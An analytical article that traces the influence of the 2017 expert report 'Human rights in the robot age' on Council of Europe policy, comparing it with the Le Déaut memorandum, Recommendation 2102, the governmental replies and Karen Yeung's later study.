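# The 2017 report "Human rights in the robot age" and its influence on Council of Europe AI policy

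## What the 2017 report argued and whom it was written for

*Human rights in the robot age* (2017), by Rinie van Est and Joost Gerritsen, is an expert report on what robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and virtual reality mean for human rights. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe commissioned and paid for it as background to the Assembly's Recommendation 2102, adopted on 28 April 2017. Van Est and Gerritsen urged the Assembly to call for a new treaty. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, for signature in 2024. How much credit the report deserves for that treaty depends first on what Van Est and Gerritsen asked for and what the Assembly could deliver.

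### The Council of Europe and its instruments

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its 1949 Statute gives it two organs. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their stand-ins with one vote each, acts on behalf of the organisation and decides, among other things, whether to conclude a treaty. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, debates and sends its conclusions to the Committee as recommendations, which the Assembly adopts by two thirds of the votes cast.

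Governments must reply jointly to a recommendation from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, but they don't have to follow it. The reply is due within six months whenever possible, according to the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts*. The Assembly says in *The powers of the Assembly* that it has inspired around 40 per cent of the organisation's 200-plus treaties, though "inspiring" a treaty can mean very different degrees of influence.

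Guidelines, which do not bind states either, set out how a body within the organisation thinks governments or companies should apply existing principles to a new problem. In January 2017, for example, the consultative committee of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty adopted guidelines on big data.

A convention is a treaty and can bind states. The Committee of Ministers adopts the text, but conventions owe their legal existence to the consent of the states that sign and ratify them, according to the Council of Europe's *About Treaties*. A state that never ratifies has no obligations under the treaty, and the Council of Europe's Treaty Office sets no deadline for deciding.

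The data protection treaty, Convention 108, shows how long this can take. It dates from 1981 and sets out principles for collecting and automatically processing personal data fairly and lawfully. It also gives people the right to find out whether someone stores data about them and to have errors corrected. In 2017 the Council of Europe was modernising it. By 15 May 2026 the modernised version had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to the Council's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

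### The authors and the commission

In 2017 van Est was research coordinator at the Rathenau Instituut, an institute in The Hague that studies how new technologies affect society. Van Est has a background in applied physics and political science and also lectured at Eindhoven University of Technology. Gerritsen was a privacy and data lawyer at Legal Beetle in the Netherlands. Linda Kool, a senior researcher at the Rathenau Instituut who worked on big data, robotics and persuasive technology, assisted them and is credited on the title page.

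The Assembly's Committee on Culture, Science, Education and Media requested the report. In September 2015 Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French parliamentarian, became rapporteur on technological convergence, AI and human rights, responsible for writing the parliamentary report on which the Assembly would vote. According to van Est and Gerritsen, his work already rested on the idea that some principles of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, might usefully apply outside medicine. The central model for their argument therefore came at least partly from the assignment itself. Van Est and colleagues had also contributed ideas to the Council of Europe earlier, in a 2014 report on converging technologies for its bioethics committee.

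The research ran from July 2016 to April 2017, and the Rathenau Instituut (2017) published the 57-page report on 11 May, thirteen days after the Assembly's vote. The published version reprints the Assembly's recommendation, so Le Déaut must have worked from an earlier draft.

### Converging technologies and a gap in the law

Van Est and Gerritsen start from four fields that increasingly contribute to one another's progress: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technology. Borrowing from the economist W. Brian Arthur, they see two trends in this convergence. "Biology is becoming technology" means that engineers learn to measure, redesign and repair living things much as they would a bridge, for example through gene editing and deep brain stimulation. "Technology is becoming biology" means that engineers build lifelike properties, such as autonomy and intelligent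 behaviour, into technologies like robots, avatars and AI.

Human rights law had so far concentrated on biology becoming technology, especially treatments and devices that work inside the body. The Oviedo Convention is the main product of that work. Machines that stay outside the body had received very little attention from a human rights perspective, although they also affect how people think, behave and deal with one another. The two categories overlap. The report lists persuasive technology as an example of biology becoming technology, but uses e-coaches, which are persuasive technology, as a case study of the opposite trend. In practice, the two groups differ in whether the device is invasive.

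"Human rights in the robot age" examines how six technologies might strengthen or threaten rights that Europeans already have, chiefly under the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950. The six are self-driving cars, care robots, e-coaches (apps and wristbands that track behaviour and advise on changing it), AI that sorts people into groups, AI in courts, and virtual and augmented reality. The report is based on desk research, mainly using documents of international organisations. It states that neither its set of technologies nor its list of human rights problems is complete. For example, it leaves out predictive policing because the Council of Europe had already covered it.

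Much of the privacy chapter in "Human rights in the robot age" describes existing law, including Convention 108 and the EU's data protection rules. But the report argues that a company may comply with every data protection rule and still interfere with private life, because Article 8 of the ECHR also protects autonomy and self-determination. The gap in the law therefore concerned influence over people more than the handling of their data. The best illustration is a 2012 experiment in which Facebook and academics at Cornell University tried to influence the emotions of almost 700,000 users by changing their newsfeeds, without informed consent. Doctors need consent for an intervention under the Oviedo Convention, and psychologists have ethics codes for their experiments, but it was unclear whether such codes applied to a website.

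### Care robots and family life

In discussing care robots, for example, van Est and Gerritsen read Article 8 as including a right to establish and develop relationships with other human beings, which they classify as part of family life. The European Court of Human Rights has usually treated relationships in general as part of private life, so their classification is a little imprecise.

A care robot can encourage human contact. The Dutch robot Alice asks the people it looks after whether they have been in touch with their family lately. Studies of Paro, a soft robot seal, seem to suggest that nursing home residents become less depressed and communicate more with one another. But people readily attribute feelings and intentions to machines, and designers can exploit this. An elderly person may come to believe that a robot is a real person, such as a grandchild, and turn to it instead of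 relatives. "Human rights in the robot age" also warns of "social deskilling", its term for a risk described by the psychologist Sherry Turkle that people attached to their devices may lose the ability and the will to cope with other humans and their shortcomings.

"Human rights in the robot age" supports the benefits with studies of a robot used in nursing homes, but its evidence for the harm is less direct. It cites Turkle's work on young people and a finding that empathy had declined among American students, partly because of social media. Neither concerns care robots or the elderly. The risk is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one in 2017, and it leads only to a mild suggestion that the Council of Europe could form an opinion on how to design information technology that complies with the right to respect for family life.

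The report's discussion of human dignity shows that much depends on a robot's design. Users of a feeding robot named My Spoon said it gave them back their dignity because they could eat independently and in private. Some older people in South Korea who were candidates to use a feeding robot hated having the bowls right in front of their mouths and wanted them on the table.

### The call for a convention

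In their main recommendation, Van Est and Gerritsen asked the Assembly to call for a convention on robot ethics or, preferably, on safeguarding human rights in the robot age. The treaty would create common guiding principles for the Internet of Things, which they took to include the internet, robotics, AI, and virtual and augmented reality. As a precedent, they pointed to the Assembly's call for a convention on bioethics in the early 1990s, which led to the Oviedo Convention in 1997.

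Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention was a further reason to favour that model, because it places the interests and welfare of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. "Human rights in the robot age" argued that in disputes about surveillance, governments weigh each new measure separately, national security or the economy usually wins, and privacy gradually erodes. The Oviedo Convention showed that a treaty could favour the individual by default.

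The Oviedo Convention is a weaker precedent for what the Parliamentary Assembly can achieve than "Human rights in the robot age" suggests. In June 1990, European justice ministers meeting in Istanbul took up a proposal by the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Catherine Lalumière, and recommended that the organisation's bioethics experts examine the possibility of a framework convention, according to the *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997). The Committee of Ministers instructed the experts to do so, and they had already set up a study group when the Assembly offered its "formal support" in *Preparation of a convention on bioethics* (1991).

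The Assembly did influence the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (the Oviedo Convention, 1997). It had asked for a main text of general principles with separate protocols on specific subjects. In September 1991 the Committee of Ministers ordered a framework convention with protocols, beginning with organ transplants and medical research, both of which had been on the Assembly's list. The convention's preamble cites the Assembly's recommendation by number. But governments were already considering a treaty, so the convention is not evidence that the Assembly can initiate one.

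The treaty entered into force in December 1999, and 31 states had ratified it by 14 November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Germany and the United Kingdom had not signed it. The Netherlands, home of the Rathenau Instituut, signed it the day it opened for signature but had not ratified it.

### Eleven requests

Alongside the main recommendation, van Est and Gerritsen listed requests to the Council of Europe as a whole and offered them as an initial agenda for preparing the convention.

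| Heading | What the Council of Europe could do |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Take a stance on mass data processing and reinforce the principles in its conventions |
| Private life | Form an opinion on psychological experiments online and on persuasion software; clarify whether firms should follow psychologists' ethics codes |
| Family life | Form an opinion on how to design technology that respects family life |
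| Human dignity | Provide guidelines on engineering methods that respect dignity, with vulnerable groups in mind |
| Possessions | Provide guidance on the limits of ownership, tangible and intangible |
| Safety and liability | Offer guidelines on apportioning liability for robots |
| Freedom of expression | Clarify the role of Google and Facebook as news editors; provide a blueprint for using their algorithms to the benefit of human rights |
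| Discrimination | Shed light on algorithmic accountability and on how developers can avoid discrimination |
| Fair trial | Establish minimum norms for courts that use AI |
| Not being measured, analysed or coached | Clarify to what extent the right to privacy implies this |
| Meaningful human contact | Clarify to what extent the right to family life should include this |

Only the entry on personal data opens with "we recommend". The other ten describe what the Council of Europe "could" do, which in most cases is to provide opinions, guidance or clarification. None of these requires a treaty. The request on courts is the most concrete. It was meant to stop each country from devising its own framework and giving defendants and litigants different levels of protection.

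### The two proposed rights

The last two headings are the report's most original contribution. The right to not be measured, analysed or coached updates the "right to be let alone" that the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis set out in 1890. Its three verbs match the stages of a loop that van Est and Gerritsen found in digital technology generally, in which devices collect data about people, software turns the data into profiles, and someone uses the profiles to steer behaviour.

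"Human rights in the robot age" argues that people should be able to decide for themselves whether to take part in experiments and other activities that observe them and influence their behaviour, because opting out no longer works. When Dutch consumers worried about shops tracking them through Wi-Fi, two members of the government replied that people could switch off their phones. That advice once worked for desktop computers, but it is poor advice where sensors and cameras operate at a distance and most people do not know they are there. The report acknowledges that states rely on information about citizens to make policy, but it does not work out what the exceptions should be.

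The right to meaningful human contact adapts a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, where scientists had called for "meaningful human control". Van Est and Gerritsen applied the idea to settings in which human contact is central, such as raising children and caring for the elderly. They cited research on solitary confinement, which deprives prisoners of most meaningful social interaction, and researchers who doubt that a robot can make up for missing human company in old age. They did not say who would have to provide the contact or who would pay for it. They also quoted the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, which had warned in January 2017 that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care. Mentions of human contact in later texts on care could therefore come from either source.

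"Human rights in the robot age" claims these rights more firmly in some places than in others. In the preface, the institute's director, Melanie Peters, argues for two novel human rights. The main text calls them "potential" rights, puts "novel" in quotation marks, and presents them as elaborations of existing rights. Its strongest wording recommends that the Council of Europe recognise a right to "onlife anonymity", meaning anonymity in a life that is online and offline at once, either as an independent right or as a clarified part of privacy. The formal recommendations say only that the Council of Europe "could clarify" how far the rights to privacy and family life already cover what the new rights would protect, which it could have done with a few paragraphs of guidance on Article 8.

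## From the expert report to Recommendation 2102: what the texts show

The Assembly never voted on *Human rights in the robot age*. The Rathenau Instituut's Dutch summary, *Mensenrechten in het Robottijdperk*, mistakenly states that the Assembly adopted the report on 28 April 2017. According to the Assembly's own news item, *Intelligent artefacts should not challenge different dimensions of human rights*, it adopted a recommendation that day based on a report by Le Déaut. Van Est and Gerritsen could therefore influence the Assembly mainly through Le Déaut, and comparing the texts is the best way to judge how far they did.

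### The procedure, 2015 to 2017

The process began a year before the Rathenau Instituut started its research. On 24 June 2015 Le Déaut, Abad and colleagues (2015) tabled a motion called *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, a title that all the later Assembly documents on the subject share. The signatories asked who would be responsible for robots' acts, and they expected driverless vehicles and "humanoid caregivers" in the near future. Self-driving cars and care robots, two of the six technologies in the expert report, were therefore on the Assembly's agenda before it commissioned the report.

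The Committee on Culture, Science, Education and Media received the motion on 28 September 2015 and made Le Déaut rapporteur that month. Van Est presented a version of the expert report to the committee in December 2016. The committee heard five other experts, among them Raja Chatila, director of a robotics institute in Paris; Gérard Lommel, vice-chair of the consultative committee of Convention 108; and Dafna Feinholz, who led UNESCO's work on bioethics.

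On 22 March 2017 the committee unanimously adopted a draft recommendation. The Assembly issued it on 10 April as the first part of document 14288, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (Le Déaut, 2017). The rest of the document is a 77-paragraph explanatory memorandum in Le Déaut's own name (the Le Déaut memorandum).

The Assembly's Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights then gave an opinion on the draft. Its rapporteur, the Latvian parliamentarian Boriss Cilevičs, supported the draft "by and large" in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017) and proposed four amendments, which the committee approved on 25 April.

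Three days later the Assembly accepted all four without objection and adopted the recommendation by 43 votes to 0, with no abstentions, according to the verbatim record, PACE's *Eighteenth sitting* (2017). The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support than it looks, because attendance was poor that Friday morning. Le Déaut complained that a debate at the end of the week did not count as one of the Assembly's most important, and the vice-president in the chair regretted that not everyone had been there to listen.

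Members voted only on the recommendation. The memorandum is Le Déaut's own explanation of it, so a proposal that appears only in the memorandum never became the Assembly's position.

### What Le Déaut took from the expert report

Le Déaut thanked van Est and Gerritsen in the memorandum and wrote that its next two chapters, on technological convergence and existing human rights, drew on "the discussions we have had with the Rathenau Institute and with other experts". If anything, this understates how much he relied on the expert report. The chapter that follows them, on the two proposed rights, is just as close to the report, and much of what Le Déaut took from the report was its wording.

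The clearest example is a passage in both texts on how separate "mini debates" about surveillance erode privacy. Van Est and Gerritsen conclude that the sum of these debates is "the gradual but steady dissolving of privacy and anonymity for the individual". In paragraph 61 of the memorandum, Le Déaut describes "the gradual but steady dissolving of the privacy and anonymity of the individual". The preceding sentences are also almost identical. The memorandum has "cumulative" instead of "accumulative" and leaves out the phrase "about a certain topic", which describes the "mini debates" in the report.

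Le Déaut probably took the shared wording from van Est and Gerritsen, rather than the reverse. The wording alone doesn't prove this, because the Rathenau Instituut published their report two weeks after the vote and reprinted the recommendation in it. But Le Déaut's memorandum uses Dutch material that a French parliamentarian working alone would hardly have chosen. It cites four earlier works that van Est wrote or edited, and a decision by the Dutch data protection authority that is available only in Dutch. Its examples include the Dutch care robot Alice and the Dutch government's advice to people who didn't want shops to track their phones. Le Déaut also remarked in a footnote that van Est's December paper contained many references to scholarly studies, so a substantial text already existed by then.

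### The four texts compared

The table uses the printed version of the expert report. The draft is the one that the culture committee adopted on 22 March.

| Subject | Van Est and Gerritsen | Le Déaut's memorandum | Draft recommendation | Recommendation 2102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | A new convention | Extend some Oviedo principles beyond medicine | Guidelines and a "consistent legal framework" | As in the draft |
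| AI in courts | Minimum norms | Minimum standards | Common framework of standards | As in the draft (9.2) |
| Persuasion software | Form an opinion on how it can respect people's agency | Developers should disclose their methods | Guidelines on design and use | Almost as in the draft (9.1.5) |
| Being measured, analysed or coached | Clarify whether privacy covers this | Introduce a right to refuse | Recognise a new right to refuse | As in the draft (9.4) |
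| Human contact | Clarify whether family life covers this | Introduce a right to choose a human or a robot | Recognise this right in care for elderly and disabled people | Almost as in the draft (9.4) |
| Property | Guidance on the limits of ownership | Discussion, with a possible rule on owners' consent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Google and Facebook | Clarify their duties as editors; blueprint for their algorithms | Blueprint only | Nothing | Nothing |
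| Responsibility for harm | Guidelines on dividing liability | Clarification needed | Accountability of operators, mainly for data processing | Humans always accountable (9.1.1) |
| Human control of machines | Discussion, but no request | Discussion, but no separate proposal | All machines to remain under human control | As in the draft (9.3) |
| Human being above society and science | A reason to follow the Oviedo Convention | Nothing | Nothing | New paragraph 4 |
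| Automated targeting of people | Nothing | Outside the memorandum's scope | Nothing | New paragraph 10 |

The request on courts survived most fully. Le Déaut repeated the reasoning behind it almost word for word, and the final wording is slightly stronger. Van Est and Gerritsen asked for norms "to be taken into account", whereas PACE's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), the official text of Recommendation 2102, has standards "to be complied with". But it lists these standards among subjects for guidelines, and guidelines cannot oblige any court to comply.

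Both the expert report and the memorandum set out principles for judges who use AI, such as remaining responsible for the decision and recording any departure from the system's advice. The recommendation includes none of these principles. Le Déaut was also less careful about the evidence than Van Est and Gerritsen. They attribute to one legal scholar the view that computers could decide uncomplicated cases in a way compatible with the right to a fair trial, while Le Déaut writes in the memorandum that "we can assume" this.

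Paragraph 9.1.5, on persuasion software, seems to combine two of the expert report's requests. One was about software that respects people's agency, and the other was about engineering methods that allow AI and robotics to "fully respect the individual's dignity and rights", with vulnerable groups such as the elderly in mind. The Assembly asked for guidelines on persuasion software and AI algorithms that "fully respect the dignity and human rights of all users", especially elderly and disabled people. The phrase "persuasion software" does not occur in the memorandum, where Le Déaut writes of "persuasive technologies", so whoever drafted the recommendation probably had some version of the Rathenau Instituut's own list of requests at hand.

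The Assembly went further on the two proposed rights than van Est and Gerritsen had formally asked. They wanted the Council of Europe to clarify how far existing rights already gave the same protection. Le Déaut suggested "introducing" the rights, and paragraph 9.4 proposes guidelines on "the recognition of new rights". Guidelines are an odd way to do this, because they cannot create a right enforceable against a government.

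The rights also became narrower. The right to not be measured, analysed or coached became an ability to refuse profiling, location tracking and manipulation by a "coach". People can only refuse what they know about, and van Est and Gerritsen had argued that most people don't notice sensors that work at a distance. The right to meaningful human contact became a choice between a person and a robot for elderly and disabled people in care. It no longer covered children, whom van Est and Gerritsen had also had in mind. The provisional text of 28 April still used the phrase "human contact", but the official version has "contact with a human being".

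### What the Assembly left out

The most important omission is the convention. Le Déaut thought that some principles of the Oviedo Convention "could be extended" beyond medicine but did not say by what instrument. The memorandum's most specific idea about legislation was "biodegradable rules", laws that parliaments review regularly. Le Déaut wanted them in certain cases because technology changes faster than lawmakers can respond. This idea is hard to reconcile with a treaty, since states can take decades to update one, as the history of Convention 108 shows.

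In the recommendation, the Assembly asked for guidelines. It also wanted the Council of Europe to work closely with the European Union and UNESCO towards "a consistent legal framework" and effective international supervision. This wording allows for a treaty but does not request one. It could also mean only that the three organisations should avoid contradicting one another.

Some members talked about treaties in the debate, but nobody tabled an amendment calling for a new one. Stefan Schennach of Austria, speaking for the Socialist Group, to which Le Déaut also belonged, wanted "many conventions" as well as national laws. Raphaël Comte, a Swiss liberal, preferred minimal framework legislation and warned that parliamentarians love to legislate and sometimes overdo it. A Norwegian member speaking for the Unified European Left praised the existing conventions and wanted the Council of Europe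 to promote them.

The memorandum discusses property and the duties of information gatekeepers, but the draft recommendation includes neither. Le Déaut asked whether landowners also own the virtual space above their land, a question that arose when Pokémon Go placed characters on private property. He also raised the possibility of a rule that manufacturers need the owner's permission to interfere with a device after selling it, for instance through a software update. He repeated the call for a blueprint on how Google and Facebook should use their algorithms, but left out the question of whether they have the duties of news editors. A plausible reason for omitting the gatekeepers from the draft recommendation is that the committee would prepare a separate report on social media and freedom of expression, as Le Déaut noted in the same passage. The memorandum doesn't explain why property was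 omitted.

The draft similarly gives less attention to discrimination. Le Déaut called algorithmic accountability "worth considering" as a remedy for biased software, but the draft only proposes telling people how profiling works.

### What came from elsewhere

All the substantive differences between the draft and the adopted text come from the Legal Affairs Committee's four amendments. The smallest added "without further delay" to the request to finish modernising Convention 108. Cilevičs pointed out that the drafting committee had completed its work in June 2016 but governments had still not adopted the result.

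The amendment on accountability, now paragraph 9.1.1, addresses the risk that programmers might try to blame an AI system for results they did not directly envisage. The European Parliament had recently asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run. Cilevičs insisted that accountability lies with human beings whatever the circumstances. The paragraph therefore holds the creators, owners and managers of AI systems accountable for human rights violations, even when no human ordered the harmful act, but it doesn't divide responsibility among them. Van Est and Gerritsen had wanted guidelines on that harder problem, which they raised after a long analysis of self-driving cars. Le Déaut cut the analysis to two paragraphs.

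Paragraph 10 is based on a 2015 Assembly resolution on drones, not on the expert report. The resolution asked states not to let automated procedures select people for targeted killing or injury, and paragraph 10 extends that request to other combat equipment that uses AI. Le Déaut had explicitly left military robots out of the memorandum.

It is less clear whether the expert report influenced paragraph 4, which recalls Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention, on the primacy of the human being. Van Est and Gerritsen rely on the same article in their case for a treaty, but the paragraph was not in Le Déaut's draft, and the Legal Affairs Committee proposed it. Cilevičs connected the article with care robots and did not mention the expert report. A lawyer looking for the Convention's central principle would have found Article 2 without help. Van Est and Gerritsen were still revising their text in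 April, so they could even have taken the emphasis from the amendment.

Cilevičs also gave the right to human contact a firmer legal basis than "Human rights in the robot age" had. He argued that completely replacing human contact with robots might raise an issue under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Governments may restrict the right to private and family life for certain purposes, but Article 3 allows no exceptions. The recommendation does not include this argument.

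Clause 9.3, on human control, was already in the draft of 22 March, so it cannot have come from the Legal Affairs Committee. It requires every machine, robot or AI artefact to remain under human control and adds that "any power it is given must be able to be withdrawn from it". Van Est and Gerritsen discuss "meaningful human control" of weapons and of AI in courts, and they mention an EU-funded project's recommendation that users should be able to switch a care robot off completely. Le Déaut repeated both points. But none of the expert report's eleven requests is about human control in general.

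Le Déaut is the most likely source of the idea of requiring human control. In a preface to the printed expert report, Le Déaut listed human control among the measures "I propose as rapporteur", and in the Assembly debate called for the law to require it. The roboticist Chatila may have contributed to the idea. Le Déaut thanked Chatila, van Est and Gerritsen in the debate, but did not say what advice Chatila had given.

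### The problem of the December version

The version that van Est presented in December 2016 would settle much of this. The committee registered it as document AS/Cult/Inf (2016) 11, but it does not appear to be publicly available. The printed report is an imperfect substitute because van Est and Gerritsen kept working on it afterwards. It cites a news story from 14 April 2017, more than three weeks after the committee adopted its draft.

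Le Déaut's memorandum also differs from the December version. Like the printed report, it refers to several events of early 2017, such as the data protection guidelines of 23 January. Either the Rathenau Instituut sent Le Déaut updates or each side added the new material separately.

Two factual differences also suggest that Le Déaut worked from something other than the printed text. The memorandum states that almost half of people online use Facebook as their main source of news. Van Est and Gerritsen, citing the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, put the share who rely mainly on social media of any kind at about 12 per cent. The higher figure may come from confusing people who get some news from Facebook with those who get most of it there. Le Déaut also dates Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions to 2014, when the researchers published it, while the printed report gives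 the correct year, 2012. Van Est and Gerritsen may have made both mistakes in an earlier draft and corrected them later, or Le Déaut may have introduced them when condensing the text.

The same uncertainty applies to the proposed convention. If van Est and Gerritsen added their main recommendation after March 2017, Le Déaut had no treaty proposal to reject. But the wording suggests that they wrote it earlier. They recommend that the Assembly "calls for the preparation of a convention" and write that a wake-up call from it "would be very welcome", which makes little sense as advice to a body that has already voted. Le Déaut therefore probably knew of the proposal and chose not to adopt it. Even the preface to the printed report, where endorsing the treaty would have carried no risk, mentions only a "harmonised legal framework".

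## How governments and expert committees responded, 2017 to 2020

European governments could answer Recommendation 2102 without saying whether they wanted a new convention, because it did not ask for one. The Committee of Ministers adopted its reply on 17 October 2017, just within the usual six months. The Committee agreed with the recommendation's "general thrust" and mostly described work already under way.

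### The Committee of Ministers' reply

| What the Assembly wanted | What the Committee of Ministers answered |
|---|---|
| Finish modernising Convention 108 without further delay | It knew the matter was urgent, but governments were still negotiating |
| A framework for care robots in the disability strategy for 2017 to 2023 | Further work could give guidance on disabled people's access to such technology |
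| A study of how connected devices and converging technologies challenge human rights | The January 2017 guidelines on big data were already a response |
| Guidelines on transparency and accountability | Convention 108 and recommendations from 2010 and 2016 dealt with this; the data protection committee would look at AI in 2018 and 2019 |
| Guidelines on new rights, including a choice of human contact in care | It had "noted" the proposals, and other work would address some of them |
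| Guidelines on AI in courts and on human control of machines | No specific answer |
| Co-operation with the EU and UNESCO towards a consistent legal framework | It agreed that co-operation should continue |

The longest part of the reply is about bioethics. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee intended to write a strategic action plan after a conference that month for the twentieth anniversary of the Oviedo Convention. The topics were genetics, technologies applied to the brain, and big data in health. Van Est and Gerritsen had complained that human rights bodies concentrated on medicine, but the Committee of Ministers' reply described more work in that field. The Assembly was partly responsible for this focus, because it had welcomed the conference in its recommendation and had linked the "social and ethical consequences" of convergence to genetics, neuroscience and big data.

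The Committee of Ministers did not use the phrase "new rights" in its reply. It listed private and family life, profiling and location tracking as areas in which the Assembly wanted guidelines, but did not specify which of them existing work would cover. It referred the issue of care for older people to its Steering Committee for Human Rights, which was due in 2018 to revisit a 2014 recommendation on older people's rights. It left out the choice between a human carer and a robot.

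The Assembly voted too late to shape the Council of Europe's new disability strategy, which the Council had presented in Nicosia a month earlier, in March 2017. The Committee of Ministers was also more concerned about disabled people's access to care robots than about people who might want to avoid them.

Some of the Committee of Ministers' wording came from specialist committees that had commented on the recommendation. Its sentence about guidelines in "a wide variety of areas" is almost identical to one in the Council of Europe's *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102(2017)* (2017), which the Steering Committee for Human Rights prepared that June. The steering committee had said it would be looking at older people's rights in 2018 anyway and "could" consider the Assembly's concerns then. The Committee of Ministers asked it to do so.

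The Council of Europe's Steering Committee on Media and Information Society thought the recommendation was closely related to the Internet of Things. Its *CDMSI comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102 (2017)* (2017) listed three existing recommendations, on business, internet freedom and the rights of internet users. The committee also mentioned that it was preparing a report on algorithms and human rights, and this report later became important. Russia's delegation declined to comment because the Assembly had suspended Russian parliamentarians.

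The bureau of the data protection committee responded most enthusiastically. In comments that the Committee of Ministers attached to its reply, the bureau regretted that six years of work on Convention 108 had not produced a result. It argued that the draft already met several of the Assembly's concerns. The draft would give people a right to know the reasoning behind automated processing whose results were applied to them, and a right not to face a significant decision based solely on such processing without having their views considered.

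The expert report does not appear in the reply or in any of these three sets of comments. The committees were responding to a short recommendation, so van Est and Gerritsen could influence them only through the parts of their argument that the Assembly had kept.

### The Dutch cabinet's response

In June 2017, the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked the government to respond to the expert report. The interior minister sent the cabinet's position to the Senate on 9 March 2018 in a letter titled *Rol van de overheid bij digitale dataverwerking en -uitwisseling II* (Ollongren, 2018). The letter also responded to another Rathenau Instituut report, on public values in the digital society.

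The cabinet credited the institute with being the first to discuss the new technologies in relation to a broad range of human rights. But it did not fully accept that the legal system was badly prepared. It argued that human rights norms are open-ended and enforceable, so legislators and courts can apply them to new situations, and that the norms left enough room to do this for the time being. The cabinet did not rule out changing the law later, but it wanted research first and had commissioned a study of how algorithms affect human rights.

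In its Dutch summary, the Rathenau Instituut calls on the Council of Europe to prepare a treaty. The cabinet's letter does not mention this proposal. Ollongren wrote only that the Netherlands was helping to develop "policy instruments" in various Council of Europe bodies and would continue to do so. The omission does not mean the cabinet rejected a treaty, but it is hard to read as support, since the letter does mention a public campaign about securing digital devices. In early 2018 the Dutch government was not publicly promoting the report's main recommendation.

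The cabinet thought the first of the two proposed rights already existed, but it described this as a right not to be structurally and covertly watched or influenced. That is narrower than a right to not be measured, analysed or coached, because it would not cover an e-coach that openly tracks its user. For intrusions by the state, the cabinet relied on Article 8 of the ECHR and on the Dutch constitution, which requires an act of parliament for such intrusions. For intrusions by companies and other private parties, it relied on the EU's data protection rules on consent and information. The cabinet did not address van Est and Gerritsen's argument that complying with such rules is not enough to protect autonomy.

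The Dutch cabinet was more receptive to the right to meaningful human contact than the Council of Europe was. It called the right a public value with features of a human right and agreed that robots should improve human relationships rather than replace them. It also promised to include the subject when it asked the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent advisory body, for advice on AI. Ollongren based the value on human dignity, citing European Court of Human Rights judgments such as *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), in which the Court held that birching a teenager was degrading punishment. This reasoning is closer to Cilevičs's argument from Article 3 than to the expert report's argument from family life.

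### Karen Yeung's study

The clearest later use of the expert report is in a study by Karen Yeung, a professorial fellow in law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham. For 2018 and 2019, the Committee of Ministers asked the media steering committee to study how new digital technologies, including AI, might affect human rights, and approved a 13-member expert committee, MSI-AUT, to help. The request resembles paragraph 8 of Recommendation 2102, in which the Assembly wanted the relevant bodies to examine how intelligent devices challenge human rights. But the introduction to the final study, *Responsibility and AI* (Yeung, 2019), traces the work to the steering committee's terms of reference, not to the Assembly.

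MSI-AUT decided in March 2018 to concentrate on who should be responsible when AI causes harm. The draft of 9 November 2018, Yeung (2018), in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, cites van Est and Gerritsen directly in at least five places:

- their conclusion that the human rights debate was lagging behind the technology
- their call for minimum norms for courts that use AI
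- their account of how surveillance makes people conform without noticing it
- their advice on persuasion software
- their discussion of dignity in care

The first three citations are also in the final study. They show that Yeung had read the report and found it useful on particular points, but not that it changed Yeung's conclusions. Yeung wrote that the study "builds on" a different work, the report on algorithms that the media steering committee had been preparing in 2017.

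Yeung credited some of van Est and Gerritsen's ideas to the Parliamentary Assembly, so counting references to their report understates its influence on Yeung. Both versions quote a passage on how "mini debates" about surveillance gradually dissolve privacy, and attribute it to the Assembly. The passage comes from the Le Déaut memorandum, on which the Assembly never voted, and Le Déaut had almost certainly taken it from the Rathenau Instituut. A footnote to the same quotation cites van Est and Gerritsen on the effects of surveillance, so a reader would think that two independent sources agreed. Yeung also credited the two proposed rights to the Assembly.

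In a footnote to the draft, Yeung noted that the Assembly "did not, however, fully take up" the Rathenau Instituut's advice on persuasion software. Van Est and Gerritsen had suggested principles of fair persuasion, under which people could monitor how information reaches them and firms would have to be open about their methods. The Assembly had not adopted these principles, as Yeung said, but it did ask for guidelines on the design and use of persuasion software, which the footnote does not mention.

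Yeung proposed a right to "cognitive sovereignty" as an alternative to the right to not be measured, analysed or coached. It would protect people against manipulation and deception, including by AI that imitates human traits or tailors what each user sees. The idea builds on the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz's right to mental self-determination, which would apply against both states and private parties. In the final study, Yeung reduced the proposal to a footnote about academic support for such a right.

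In an appendix to the draft, Yeung also suggested "a new Convention on Human rights in a Networked Digital Age". The treaty would at least require that someone be responsible for preventing harm and for answering for it afterwards. It might also set up a "global observatory" to investigate complaints and monitor the cumulative effects of technology on human rights. Van Est and Gerritsen had wanted common principles modelled on the Oviedo Convention, but Yeung did not cite them for the idea of a treaty. The two proposals share little beyond the type of instrument, and Yeung's follows from the subject of the study, so it is weak evidence that the 2017 report influenced the study. In the final version, Yeung wrote that the measures in this appendix were "not intended as recommendations".

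### The objection to a right to human contact

In the 2018 draft, Yeung argued at length against the right to meaningful human contact. Yeung accepted that care robots may threaten dignity and autonomy, but doubted that a new right would help, and noted that Article 8 of the ECHR already protects the development of relationships with others.

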